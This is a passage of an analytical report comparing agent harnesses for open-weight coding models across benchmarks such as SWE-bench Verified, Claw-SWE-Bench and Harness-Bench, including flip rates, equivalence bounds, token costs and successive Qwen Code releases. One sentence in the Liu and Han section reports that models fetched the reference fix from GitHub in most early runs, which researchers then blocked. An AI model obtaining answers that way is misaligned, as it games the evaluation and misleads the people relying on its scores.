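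Changing these parts together can raise scores substantially, even with a fairly large context window. Nemotron-3 550B scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified with all the tools and no context management, and 69.4% with context management and only bash. The same two changes raised its Terminal-Bench score from 34.8% to 50.6%. Both gains are somewhat overstated because they compare a baseline without compaction with the best of several settings, chosen after seeing the results.

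### A reviewer for a chemistry task

Harness changes can also produce large gains outside programming. *Harness-Zero* (2026) compares four setups for two open-weight models on USPTO, a chemistry benchmark. The first is mini-swe-agent alone. The second adds a reviewer, another instance of the same model that can check and replace the agent's steps. The third also gives the reviewer guidance that an automated process developed for the task. The fourth is a rewritten harness that uses ordinary code instead of a reviewer.

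| Model | mini-swe-agent | With reviewer | With reviewer and guidance | Rewritten harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.0% | 32.3% | 57.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16.0% | 12.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |

The reviewer alone did not help. Qwen3.6, the weaker model, replaced 66.0% of the steps it reviewed, and its changes did more harm than good. Adding the guidance raised both models' scores by about 24 points, which suggests that the gain came from the instructions rather than the extra layer of checking. The ordinary code did as well as the guided reviewer for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 12 points better for Qwen3.6, presumably because it doesn't rely on a weak model to judge its own work. These gains may not extend far beyond this benchmark, because guidance developed for one kind of chemistry problem could be useless for another.

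### Whether stronger models need less harness

If stronger models need less help, gains from changing only the harness should shrink as open models improve. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) go further in *Freehand*, arguing that a harness that controls too much holds the best models back. They apply the Bitter Lesson, the idea in AI that building human knowledge into a system helps at first, but general methods eventually do better.

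Microsoft's Freehand harness has a prompt of about 200 words and one tool, a shell. The model sets time limits for its commands, edits its history and receives a running count of what it has used. Codex, by comparison, starts with about 15,100 tokens of fixed instructions and 23 tools, according to Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI*.

Freehand outscored Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, each running its own developer's frontier model, in all 11 settings. It led by an average of 5.1 points and cost 49% less. With lower-tier models, the developers' harnesses won. alokrm (2026) puts the loss for weaker models at 5 to 7 points in *FreeHand Agent Harness Explained*.

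The frontier models in this comparison are all closed. The comparison also changes the prompt, tools, time limits and memory at once, so Freehand's lead over Codex or Claude Code can't show which of these held the models back. Freehand's win over a bash-only harness with a fixed workflow and fixed time limits is more informative, because it at least rules out the number of tools as the whole explanation.

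A fixed time limit on commands can make a model fail a task it could otherwise pass. *The harness that decides least wins* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) tested two of Anthropic's closed models, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5, in a prescriptive harness and a minimal one. One task included a build that took 35 seconds, but the prescriptive harness stopped every command after 20 seconds. The models passed that task in one of four runs with the prescriptive harness and in all four with the minimal one, which let them choose the time limit. They passed the other seven tasks in every run with both harnesses. Haiku, the smaller model, did not need the prescriptive harness, but the tasks were probably too easy to reveal a weakness.

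Ramp, a business-software company, compared developers' native harnesses with a generic bash-only harness across a wider range of models. micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, picked out the three largest and three smallest losses and set them against each model's score on Artificial Analysis' intelligence index:

| Model | Index | Native harness | Bash only | Change in points |
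|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Across 13 models, those with higher index scores tended to lose less in the generic harness. The trend just misses statistical significance (p = 0.051) and accounts for about 30% of the variation. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index score, yet one lost 9.8 points and the other 0.8, so something besides strength must be involved. Two OpenAI models lost the most, which could reflect how OpenAI trains its models to use tools. The OpenAI and Anthropic models are closed, and micjm doesn't give a separate trend for open models. The analysis also leaves out OpenCode, a third-party harness, and this exclusion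 may have removed open models that have no harness of their own.

In two comparisons of closed models, the gap between harnesses was also smaller for the later model. Guo and colleagues list SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of 52.8% in mini-swe-agent and 63.7% in Anthropic's harness, a gap of 10.9 points. For the later Gemini 3 Pro, the gap between mini-swe-agent and Google's harness is 2.0 points. Guo and colleagues caution that the settings behind such scores don't always match. In *Harness as a Service*, danjcleary reran a benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 77% in Claude Code and 93% in Cursor, and found the two harnesses 0.2 points apart with Opus 4.8.

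Saturation could explain part of this narrowing. But even on harder private tasks, where Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 solved only about half, *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) found differences of just 1.25 points between native and neutral harnesses. With 80 tasks, though, the margin of error for Opus was nearly 9 points either way. The effect of a harness can also differ in direction between capable models. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), OpenCode trailed other harnesses by 8 to 9 points on one model and led by 14 on another.

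The claim holds up better for some parts of a harness than for others. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) distinguishes parts that compensate for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed instructions, from parts that manage context, which a long enough task will always require. Fan and colleagues' results mostly fit this distinction. Planning raised only the weakest model's score, while context management in a small window helped the strongest models most. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) argues that on short problems extra structure mainly helps weaker models, but that it can let stronger models handle complex tasks. If so, the small gaps for recent models on SWE-bench may not hold for work that lasts for days.

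A downloaded open model doesn't improve, so a harness that compensates for its weaknesses stays useful. But new harnesses may not provide that help if their developers design them for the latest frontier models. Evidence from Zeng and colleagues suggests that moving an older, weaker open model to a harness like Freehand could lower its score, so its users might do better to keep a more prescriptive one. The strongest open models, however, may work well in new minimal harnesses. Nemotron-3 550B did better on SWE-bench Verified with bash alone, and Kimi K3 resolves nearly all of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro in mini-swe-agent.

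## Experiments that swap one complete harness for another

People who download an open model usually choose a complete harness and accept its prompts, tools and context management. Experiments that swap complete harnesses measure how much this choice affects the model's score, but they rarely show which part of the harness caused the difference. Their results seem to conflict. In some studies, one model's score varies by 10 to 40 points between harnesses. In others, most harnesses score within 5 points of each other, which is hardly more than the variation between two runs of the same harness.

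### Studies with large spreads

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, compared seven general-purpose harnesses on 350 GitHub issues in eight groups of programming languages. General-purpose harnesses such as OpenClaw handle office software and web browsing as well as code. Each harness received the same task prompt, up to an hour per task and no internet access. The researchers ran every combination of model and harness three times, with these average resolve rates:

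| Harness | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% | 62.8% | 81.7% |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% | 60.9% | 79.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% | 58.3% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1% | 56.8% | 76.5% |
| nanobot | 68.7% | 52.5% | 79.6% |
| Meta-Harness | 65.7% | 45.1% | 74.9% |
| GenericAgent | 62.9% | 38.5% | 71.5% |
| Spread in points | 10.2 | 24.3 | 10.2 |

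Qwen 3.6-flash appears to be a hosted version of the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, since Zheng and colleagues cite that model's release as their source for it.

GenericAgent, a harness designed to save tokens, accounts for much of the spread in scores. It scored lowest with all three models, and Meta-Harness scored second lowest. An automated process had developed Meta-Harness from GenericAgent using feedback from the same tasks. The other five harnesses are within 4.4 points of each other with GLM 5.1 and within 5.6 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With Qwen 3.6-flash they are up to 10.3 points apart, a large difference for three-run averages on 350 tasks.

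The way a harness connects to the benchmark can affect scores more than the harness itself. Zheng and colleagues also ran GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw with a bare adapter, so the model had to write its own patch. Patches have a strict format, and one wrong line number or missing final newline can prevent the grader from applying them. Patches failed to apply on 69.1% of tasks, and the resolve rate was 19.3%. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark software generated the patch. Fewer than 1.5% of patches then failed to apply, and the resolve rate was 71.2%.

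This 52-point increase is mostly a correction to the measurement, because even with the bare adapter the agent resolved about 62% of the tasks where its patch could be applied.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) tested seven harnesses with ten models on 274 office and software tasks, such as cleaning sales data or collecting application documents. Each task is scored from 0 to 100, with partial credit for completed parts, so a point isn't a percentage point of tasks solved. Nine of the ten models averaged 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. The tenth, the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a difference of 39.2 points.

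Part of the reason is a missing tool, as with gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3.8-27B often called a tool for reading text files, which OpenCode has and Goose doesn't. Other models used Goose's shell to read the files. But Yao and colleagues found calls to missing tools on only 33 of the 261 tasks whose logs they inspected. Even if the model would otherwise have earned full marks on all 33, they would explain less than 13 of the 39 points. In some other Goose runs, the model made the key decisions correctly but never wrote the plan the task required. Gemma-4-31B, the only other model the researchers hosted themselves, also did worst in Goose and Nanobot, so these two harnesses may work badly with locally hosted models.

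The choice of harness affected how often models earned full marks more than it affected their average score. GLM-5.3 earned full marks on 35.8% of tasks in OpenCode and 22.3% in Codex. Users would find it hard to benefit from such differences, because many did not carry over to new tasks. Yao and colleagues picked the best harness for each model on one set of tasks, then tested those choices on other tasks. Compared with using one harness for every model, this raised the share of full marks by 2.5 to 2.7 points and changed the average score by no more than 0.14.

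Some sources still quote larger figures from earlier versions of both papers. Liu and Han, for example, give a spread of 27.4 points for Claw-SWE-Bench and 23.8 for Harness-Bench. In the current version of Harness-Bench, each harness's average over all models is between 59.7 and 66.3.

The same model can be sensitive to the harness on one benchmark and not on another. GLM-5.1's scores were 10.2 points apart on Claw-SWE-Bench but within 0.9 points of each other in four harnesses on *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long workflows in several languages. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's scores on PolyWorkBench varied by 12.7 points. Claude Opus 4.8, a strong closed model, had the widest spread, scoring 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex.

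### Reruns as a yardstick

A score difference between two harnesses is hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary when the same model repeats the same tasks in the same harness. Liu and Han therefore compared harness swaps with such reruns. They used three popular coding harnesses, Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode, and left most settings at their defaults. Their seven models included the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.8-27B, two DeepSeek models and the closed Claude Opus 5.5. They reran every model in at least one harness, and five of the seven in all three.

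Liu and Han divided tasks from SWE-bench Verified into a hard set of 45, which annotators expected to take a person more than an hour each, and an easier set of 447. They blocked internet access after early runs in which DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the reference fix from GitHub 71% of the time. Of the runs that fetched it, 96% passed.

To compare two runs, they counted the tasks that passed in one and failed in the other. If b tasks passed only in the first run, c passed only in the second, and both runs attempted n tasks, then

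flip rate = (b + c) / n

On the hard tasks, swapping the harness changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one, with a median flip rate of 13% for each. Switching to a different model in the same harness flipped 26%. The larger set gave a similar result for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with flip rates of 6 to 8% for reruns and 7 to 8% for harness swaps.

Equal flip rates don't prove that the harnesses are equally good. If every flip went in the same direction, a flip rate of 13% would mean a gain of 13 points, whereas the flips in a rerun go both ways and mostly cancel. To find out whether a harness reliably wins particular tasks, Liu and Han looked at hard tasks on which two harnesses disagreed in both of two runs with the Qwen models. The same harness won both times in 5 of 12 cases, which is about what chance would produce. When they compared the two Qwen models instead, the same model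 won both times in 10 of 15 cases. These samples are small, but there is no sign in them of a lasting advantage for any harness.

The agents also tended to edit the same files whichever harness they used. Liu and Han scored the overlap between the sets of edited files from 0 to 1, where 1 means the sets are identical. The average overlap was 0.80 between reruns, 0.79 between harnesses and 0.74 between models. All three values are high because most of these fixes involve a single file. Only the drop for a different model is too large to be due to chance.

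### How large a difference could remain

Liu and Han calculate that an evaluator with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. They therefore used the larger set to calculate equivalence bounds, which show how large a difference could still be consistent with the data. For example, if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5 points, they can rule out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction, with a 5% risk of error on each side.

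The table shows the differences in resolve rate on the larger set, with 90% intervals. A positive number means the harness named first did better.

| Model | Claude Code vs mini-swe-agent | Claude Code vs OpenCode | mini-swe-agent vs OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.1) | +2.9 (−0.3 to 6.1) | +4.7 (1.6 to 7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to 1.0) | +7.9 (4.8 to 10.9) | +9.2 (6.1 to 12.3) |
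| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 (0.0 to 3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 (0.4 to 3.9) | +1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.2) |

Eight of the twelve intervals fit within 5 points. The other four all involve OpenCode with a Qwen model. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent differ by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2. This small difference is surprising because Claude Code sends the most fixed text with every step and mini-swe-agent sends the least.

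Liu and Han first planned to use a margin of 10 points and tightened it to 5 after running the larger set. Changing a margin after seeing the results is normally suspicious, but this change made the test harder to pass. A single model could still have a real gain of 3 or 4 points within the 5-point margin.

One run, even on several hundred tasks, may not be enough to show that one harness is better than another. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-swe-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. With both runs combined, the difference was 1.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

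The harnesses were also close on other kinds of work, though Liu and Han tested these mainly with one model. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no better in DeepSeek's own harness, where it solved 21 of the 45 hard coding tasks, as many as in its first run in Claude Code.

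### Two exceptions with OpenCode

The clearest harness effect in the study is that Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode. Much of this gap seems to come from very long responses. OpenCode limits each response to about 32,000 tokens, and the model sometimes reached this limit while still reasoning. OpenCode ended 34 runs this way, most of them before the model had edited anything, and 33 of the 34 failed. Claude Code also cut off responses in 52 runs, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one of those runs ended at the limit.

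Two attempted fixes had modest effects. Liu and Han raised the limit to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks, and successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 runs (p = 0.076). In a separate test on 41 tasks, they made OpenCode prompt the model to continue, as Claude Code does, and the resolve rate rose from 58.5% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. Excluding tasks on which either harness hit a limit or lost a run reduced OpenCode's deficit to 3.4 points against Claude Code and 4.6 against mini-swe-agent, so limits such as the response cap may explain about half the gap.

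With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode had the largest lead in the study. It solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of the two runs, while mini-swe-agent solved 21 and 20, a difference of about 14 percentage points. The lead appeared in both runs, so it is probably not just luck, but it was the largest of 21 differences on the hard set, and the largest of many estimates tends to be too high. On the larger set, OpenCode led mini-swe-agent by less than 2 points with the same model, so most of the lead did not carry over to easier tasks from the same benchmark.

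### Nearly perfect scores on SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan and colleagues also swapped harnesses when they repaired SWE-Bench Pro. They ran three open-weight models on all 642 tasks in mini-swe-agent, Pi and OpenCode. The last column gives the number of tasks solved on the benchmark's 51-task Hard split, with the harnesses in the same order.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread in points | Hard tasks solved |
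|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 | 43, 44, 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 | 45, 41, 45 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 | 29, 21, 32 |

Scores this close to 100% leave little room for harnesses to differ. The Hard split partly avoids this problem because it contains only tasks that at least two of five model families failed. GLM-5.3 failed seven or eight of these tasks with each harness, but the three harnesses' scores still differed by only one task.

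For Inkling, the weakest of the three models, high scores on the full benchmark hid part of the difference between harnesses. Its spread grows from 7.5 points on all tasks to 21.6 on the Hard split. Kimi K3's spread also grows, to 7.8 points, but that is only four tasks and could be chance. Part of Kimi K3's lower score in Pi on the full benchmark also comes from a technical fault. Pi and OpenCode put a different version of Node on the agent's path than the grader uses, which crashed the grader in five of Kimi K3's runs in Pi and two in OpenCode.

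Dan and colleagues also divided the variation in pass-or-fail outcomes among its sources. The task accounts for 31.7% of the variance, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29%, and particular pairings of model and harness for 0.36%. The remaining 65.0% is variation between runs on the same task. The model and harness shares look small because single outcomes vary so much. Average scores have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points across models and about 1.3 points across harnesses, so the model mattered about three times as much as the harness, even though all three models were fairly strong.

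### Three more comparisons

Three other studies found little or no difference in success between harnesses. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, used 50 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench Pro. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, gave agents deliberately slowed web applications, each made of several cooperating services, and scored the agents on the share of the added delay they removed. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave agents chains of 20 coding requests, each starting from the code the agent left after the previous one. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all the hidden tests.

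| Study | Tasks | Harnesses | Effect of the harness | Effect of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vats and Golev | 50, one run each, two models | Goose, OpenCode, OpenHands | 0 to 8 points | 4 to 10 points |
| Zhang, Guan and colleagues | 65, three runs each, three models | OpenCode, OpenHands, Claude Code | at most 3.3 points on average, not significant | up to 12.7 points |
| Cuadron and Gupta | chains of 20 requests, four models | mini-swe-agent, Codex, OpenHands, Pi | no improvement over mini-swe-agent, often a loss | 39.2% to 66.7% of chains across ten models |

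In the study of slow applications, GLM-5.2 in OpenCode scored 46.6, 34.8 and 39.3 in three runs with the same setup. That 11.8-point range is wider than the gap between any two harnesses for any model in the study. The researchers could easily have ranked the harnesses differently if they had run each combination only once.

Liu and Han cite a similar result from another benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam*, where scores differed by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. Most of those figures also come from single runs.

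### Differences in cost

Harnesses often differ more in cost than in success rate. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Liu and Han calculated that each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Over two runs, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could be due to chance. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses' costs per solved task were within 5% of each other.

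Liu and Han trace the cost to three factors: the fixed text that the harness sends with every query, how much of the history it keeps, and how many steps the model takes. The fixed text is about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-swe-agent. But mini-swe-agent used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took 141 steps on average in that harness, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

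Other studies also found that spending more doesn't reliably improve results. In *Harness-Bench*, GLM-5.3 cost $1.17 per task in Nanobot and $0.21 in OpenClaw, but scored 5.6 points lower in Nanobot. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and half as many in Pi, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every harness. Sometimes, though, the cheaper harness is less accurate. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, running all 350 tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost $12 in GenericAgent and $36 in Hermes Agent, which scored 10.2 points higher.

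Vats and Golev report a far larger gap, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Most of this gap is probably due to how the tokens were counted. By their figures, Goose used only about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen 3.6 Plus, which is hard to believe for a harness that sends instructions, tool descriptions and the conversation with every query. The two harnesses also report their totals differently, which Vats and Golev acknowledge may contribute to the gap. In *Harness-Bench*, Goose used about 249,000 tokens per task and OpenCode 331,000.

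When tokens are limited, a harness that uses fewer of them can solve more tasks. Liu and Han took finished runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and counted every run that had generated more than about 7,900 tokens as a failure. Without this limit, the three harnesses had nearly identical resolve rates of about 83%. With it, Claude Code scored 53.5%, OpenCode 49.2% and mini-swe-agent 33.7%. The agents were not told about the limit and might have used fewer tokens if they had been. Still, someone who runs an open model on limited hardware may benefit more from an efficient harness than the scores without a limit suggest.

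### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compare different kinds of harness. Liu and Han used established coding harnesses, as did Dan and colleagues, while the largest gaps in *Claw-SWE-Bench* and *Harness-Bench* involve general-purpose harnesses such as GenericAgent and Nanobot. The developers of established harnesses have probably fixed most of the faults that would lower scores by many points.

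Faulty connections between harness and benchmark can also create score differences. The bare OpenClaw adapter is an extreme case, but its failures don't explain the 24.3-point spread in Zheng and colleagues' main comparison, which used the full adapter for all seven harnesses. Smaller faults are easy to miss. OpenCode downloads its search program the first time an agent needs it, which fails without internet access. Liu and Han installed the program in advance. Without it, OpenCode solved five fewer of the 45 hard tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, though a difference that small could be chance.

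The gap between the best and worst harness also tends to grow with the number of harnesses compared. According to Liu and Han, Bjarnason and colleagues found that reruns on SWE-bench Verified have a standard deviation of at least 1.5 points. If three equally good harnesses ran once each, chance alone would separate the best from the worst by about 2.5 points on average. With seven harnesses, the average gap would be about 4 points. Chance could therefore explain a good part of the smaller gaps in *Harness-Bench*, where Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, but it can't explain differences of 20 points or more.

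Context limits matter less in these studies than in experiments with small windows. Lewis's largest gains came with a window of about 20,000 tokens, but Liu and Han gave their Qwen models 131,000 tokens and Dan and colleagues allowed a million. Even then, mini-swe-agent, which has no compaction, overflowed the window on 11 of the 45 hard tasks with Qwen3.8-27B. The other harnesses solved only three of those 11, so compaction would have added few solutions. But bad compaction can do harm. In 38 of 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Nanobot, Yao and colleagues found that the harness had replaced tool results with a compaction notice before the model saw them.

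Weaker models also tend to be more sensitive to the harness. Across the ten models in *Harness-Bench*, those with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B). Similarly, Inkling on SWE-Bench Pro V2 and Qwen 3.6-flash on *Claw-SWE-Bench* were each the weakest model in their comparison and had the widest spread. Claude Opus 4.8 is an exception, with a 22.5-point spread on *PolyWorkBench*, so a high average score doesn't guarantee that a model will work well in every harness.

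Someone who already runs a strong open model in an established coding harness would probably gain at most a few points by switching to another. Much larger gains are possible if the current harness suits the model badly.

A future harness could add more than these comparisons show, because they cover only harnesses that existed in 2026, which may share the same weaknesses. Two of the studies found that agents did better when they received information that none of the tested harnesses normally supplied. Zhang, Guan and colleagues gave Qwen3.7-Max in Claude Code a tool that measures where a slow application spends its time, and its score rose from 39.4 to 47.7, though they ran this test only once. Cuadron and Gupta told agents when a request had failed the hidden tests and allowed one repair, which raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. A harness can include a measuring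 tool, but in practice it doesn't have access to hidden test results, so a user would have to supply a reliable check of their own to get the second kind of gain.

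## The same model in successive harness versions

An open model downloaded in 2024 can now run in harnesses that did not exist then. Measuring the gain requires running the same weights in older and newer versions of a harness. Ben Sghaier and colleagues did this with 35 releases of Qwen Code, in what they call the first controlled study of its kind. The model's score barely changed, but its token use per task rose by about 70%. Harness changes made a much larger difference in 2024, when coding agents were new, though the best evidence from that year comes from closed models.

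### SWE-agent in 2024

Early attempts at SWE-bench used no agent. A search program picked the files whose text best matched the bug report, and the model wrote a patch from them in a single reply. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) compared this retrieval method with two agents, one with only a plain Linux shell and the other with an interface the researchers designed for language models. All three setups used OpenAI's closed model GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 self-contained bug fixes. Some of the agents' prompts also included a demonstration, which is an example of a solved task.

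| Setup | Tasks solved | Average cost of a solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, no agent | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Plain shell, no demonstration | 7.33% | $0.79 |
| Plain shell, with demonstration | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent, no demonstration | 16.3% | – |
| SWE-agent, with demonstration | 18.00% | $1.67 |

SWE-agent's interface raises the score by 7.0 points over a plain shell when both prompts include a demonstration, and by 9.0 points when neither does. Yang and colleagues report a larger gain of 10.7 points, but they compare SWE-agent with a demonstration to a shell without one. Replacing retrieval with a plain shell raised the score by about as much, 8.3 points when the prompt included a demonstration.

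SWE-agent shows the model 100 lines of a file at a time and lets it replace a range of lines with one command. A linter, a program that checks code for errors, rejects invalid edits and prompts the model to try again. Searches return at most 50 results, and the harness collapses all but the last five tool outputs into one line each.

The score fell by 7.7 points when Yang and colleagues removed the editing command, by 5.3 when the viewer showed whole files, and by 3.0 when the harness kept the full history. With a search tool that showed results one at a time, the model tended to look through every result until it ran out of budget or context. It scored 12.0% with this tool, lower than the 15.7% it scored with no search tool. On 300 tasks, the standard error of a score near 18% is about 2 points, so the smaller of these differences could be chance.

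The researchers developed the interface for GPT-4 Turbo, but it also worked with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which solved 13.0% of the Lite tasks in SWE-agent and 4.33% with retrieval. They also tried open models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, but called their performance "subpar" and published no scores. One problem was Llama 3's context window of only 8,000 tokens, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Lewis's later results with small windows suggest that better compaction would have helped, but even his smallest window was more than twice the size of Llama 3's.

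Much of SWE-agent's interface is unnecessary for newer models. Its developers later built mini-swe-agent, and they write on its PyPI page that "a lot of this is not needed at all" now that models are more capable. According to Vals AI, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 scores 96.4% on SWE-bench Verified with mini-swe-agent's single bash tool. Even allowing for contamination, most of the improvement since 2024 must therefore have come from the models.

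### 35 releases of Qwen Code

Ben Sghaier and colleagues chose Qwen Code because it is open source, supports self-hosted models and suits the Qwen models. They tested releases from v0.0.10 to v0.10.3 with the open-weight Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct on 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Annotators had rated 20 of the issues as easy, 25 as medium and 5 as hard. The researchers ran each task twice with each release, and the 3,500 runs took several weeks of computing.

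The average resolve rate was 30.5%. Individual releases scored between 23% and 39%, and one of the earliest, v0.0.14, reached the top of that range. Resolve rates showed no significant trend across releases (rank correlation with release order = 0.208, p = 0.231). Scores varied most up to about v0.3.0 and less after that.

Token use did rise clearly across releases, with a rank correlation of 0.743 (p < 0.0001). The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens per task on average, and the latest ones used about 668,000. At a resolve rate of about 30%, tokens used per solved task rose from roughly 1.3 million to 2.2 million. For someone running an open model on their own hardware, the later releases were therefore slower or more expensive for about the same number of fixes.

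The increase has two main causes. The latest releases needed about 18% more turns than the earliest, and their first prompt, which contains the instructions and tool descriptions, was about 8% longer. These effects compound because the agent resends the longer prompt at every turn. Most of the tokens went to tasks that the agent failed. It used an average of 697,700 tokens on unresolved tasks and 258,700 on resolved ones, probably because a model that can't find the bug keeps reading, editing and testing.

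### A release that only raised the cost

A new release can use more tokens and tool calls without improving results. Versions 0.1.4 and 0.1.5 came out a day apart, and both resolved 26.0% of tasks. But average tokens per task rose 52%, from 216,600 to 329,900, and average tool calls rose from 7.28 to 10.59.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues trace the increase to two of the six code changes in the release. One rewrote the tools the model uses to search for files and text. The other changed how the harness formats tool output before passing it to the model. Both changes passed all the project's automated tests, which check whether the software works but not how many tokens an agent needs to fix a bug. A developer could easily have released v0.1.5 without noticing that it cost about 50% more to run.

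The researchers did not test the two changes separately, so it is harder to say which was responsible. The paper also contains conflicting figures. It gives the increase for v0.1.5 as 52% in one place and 139% in another, though the token counts support 52%. It gives the resolve rate of v0.5.0 as 27% in one passage and 32.5% in another, but 32.5% is odd because 100 runs can only produce whole percentages unless some are missing. The overall trend in tokens is strong enough to hold despite such errors, but the explanations for individual releases are less reliable.

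One of those explanations is a five-line fix in v0.5.1 to the default sampling parameters, which control how the model picks each token. The resolve rate rose from 27% to 34%, which the paper calls the largest improvement from a single release. The researchers used each release's own defaults, so this counts as a harness-only gain, though users could have made the same change in a settings file. The release also changed how the harness formats tool definitions, which may have contributed, and a 7-point rise could still be luck.

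### How much improvement the study could have missed

Ben Sghaier and colleagues argue that their two runs agree too closely for chance to explain the ups and downs between releases. The two runs gave the same outcome on 87.7% of tasks. That sounds high, but the other 12.3% are enough to move a release's score by several points. If two runs disagree on 12.3% of tasks, the variance of a single outcome due to chance is half of that, or 0.0615. The standard error of a release's score, averaged over 50 tasks and two runs, is then

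√(0.0615 / 100) ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5 points. Among 35 equally good releases, chance alone would separate the best from the worst by about 10 points on average. The actual gap was 16, so some releases probably were better than others, but by less than the raw scores suggest. The difference between two releases has a standard error of about 3.5 points. With 34 steps from one release to the next, one or two jumps of 7 points or more would be unsurprising even if nothing had changed.

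The same noise could hide a slow improvement. If the true trend is a straight line, a correlation of 0.208 corresponds to a rise of about 3 points from the first release to the last, with a 95% interval from roughly −2 to +7. The estimate is approximate because the spread of the scores was inferred from their range. A steady gain of 10 points on these tasks is therefore very unlikely, but a gain of 3 or 4 points is entirely possible. The study used fifty tasks, only five of them hard, so it also provides little evidence about longer or more difficult work.

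The 600-second limit on every run may have lowered the scores of later releases, since an agent that takes more turns is more likely to run out of time. If a later version of Qwen Code checked its work more thoroughly, the benefit might only appear with a longer limit. Depending on the release, 52% to 94% of tasks ended with a patch, and the limit may have cut short some of the runs that didn't. But successful runs used far fewer tokens than failed ones, so extra time may often have been wasted. Repeating a few early and late releases with a one-hour limit would settle this without much compute.

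The study may also miss the most productive period of harness development. It leaves out the eight stable releases before v0.0.10, which couldn't connect to a local model server. Qwen Code also started as a copy of Google's Gemini CLI, so even its first release had a working set of tools and a tested control loop. SWE-agent's large gains over a plain shell came from building such components for the first time.

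The period covered is also short. Qwen Code first appeared in August 2025 and the researchers' development data end in February 2026, so all 35 releases fall within about seven months, whereas people may keep using an open model for years. Other harnesses could have improved more over the same months, and a different model might have responded differently to the same releases.

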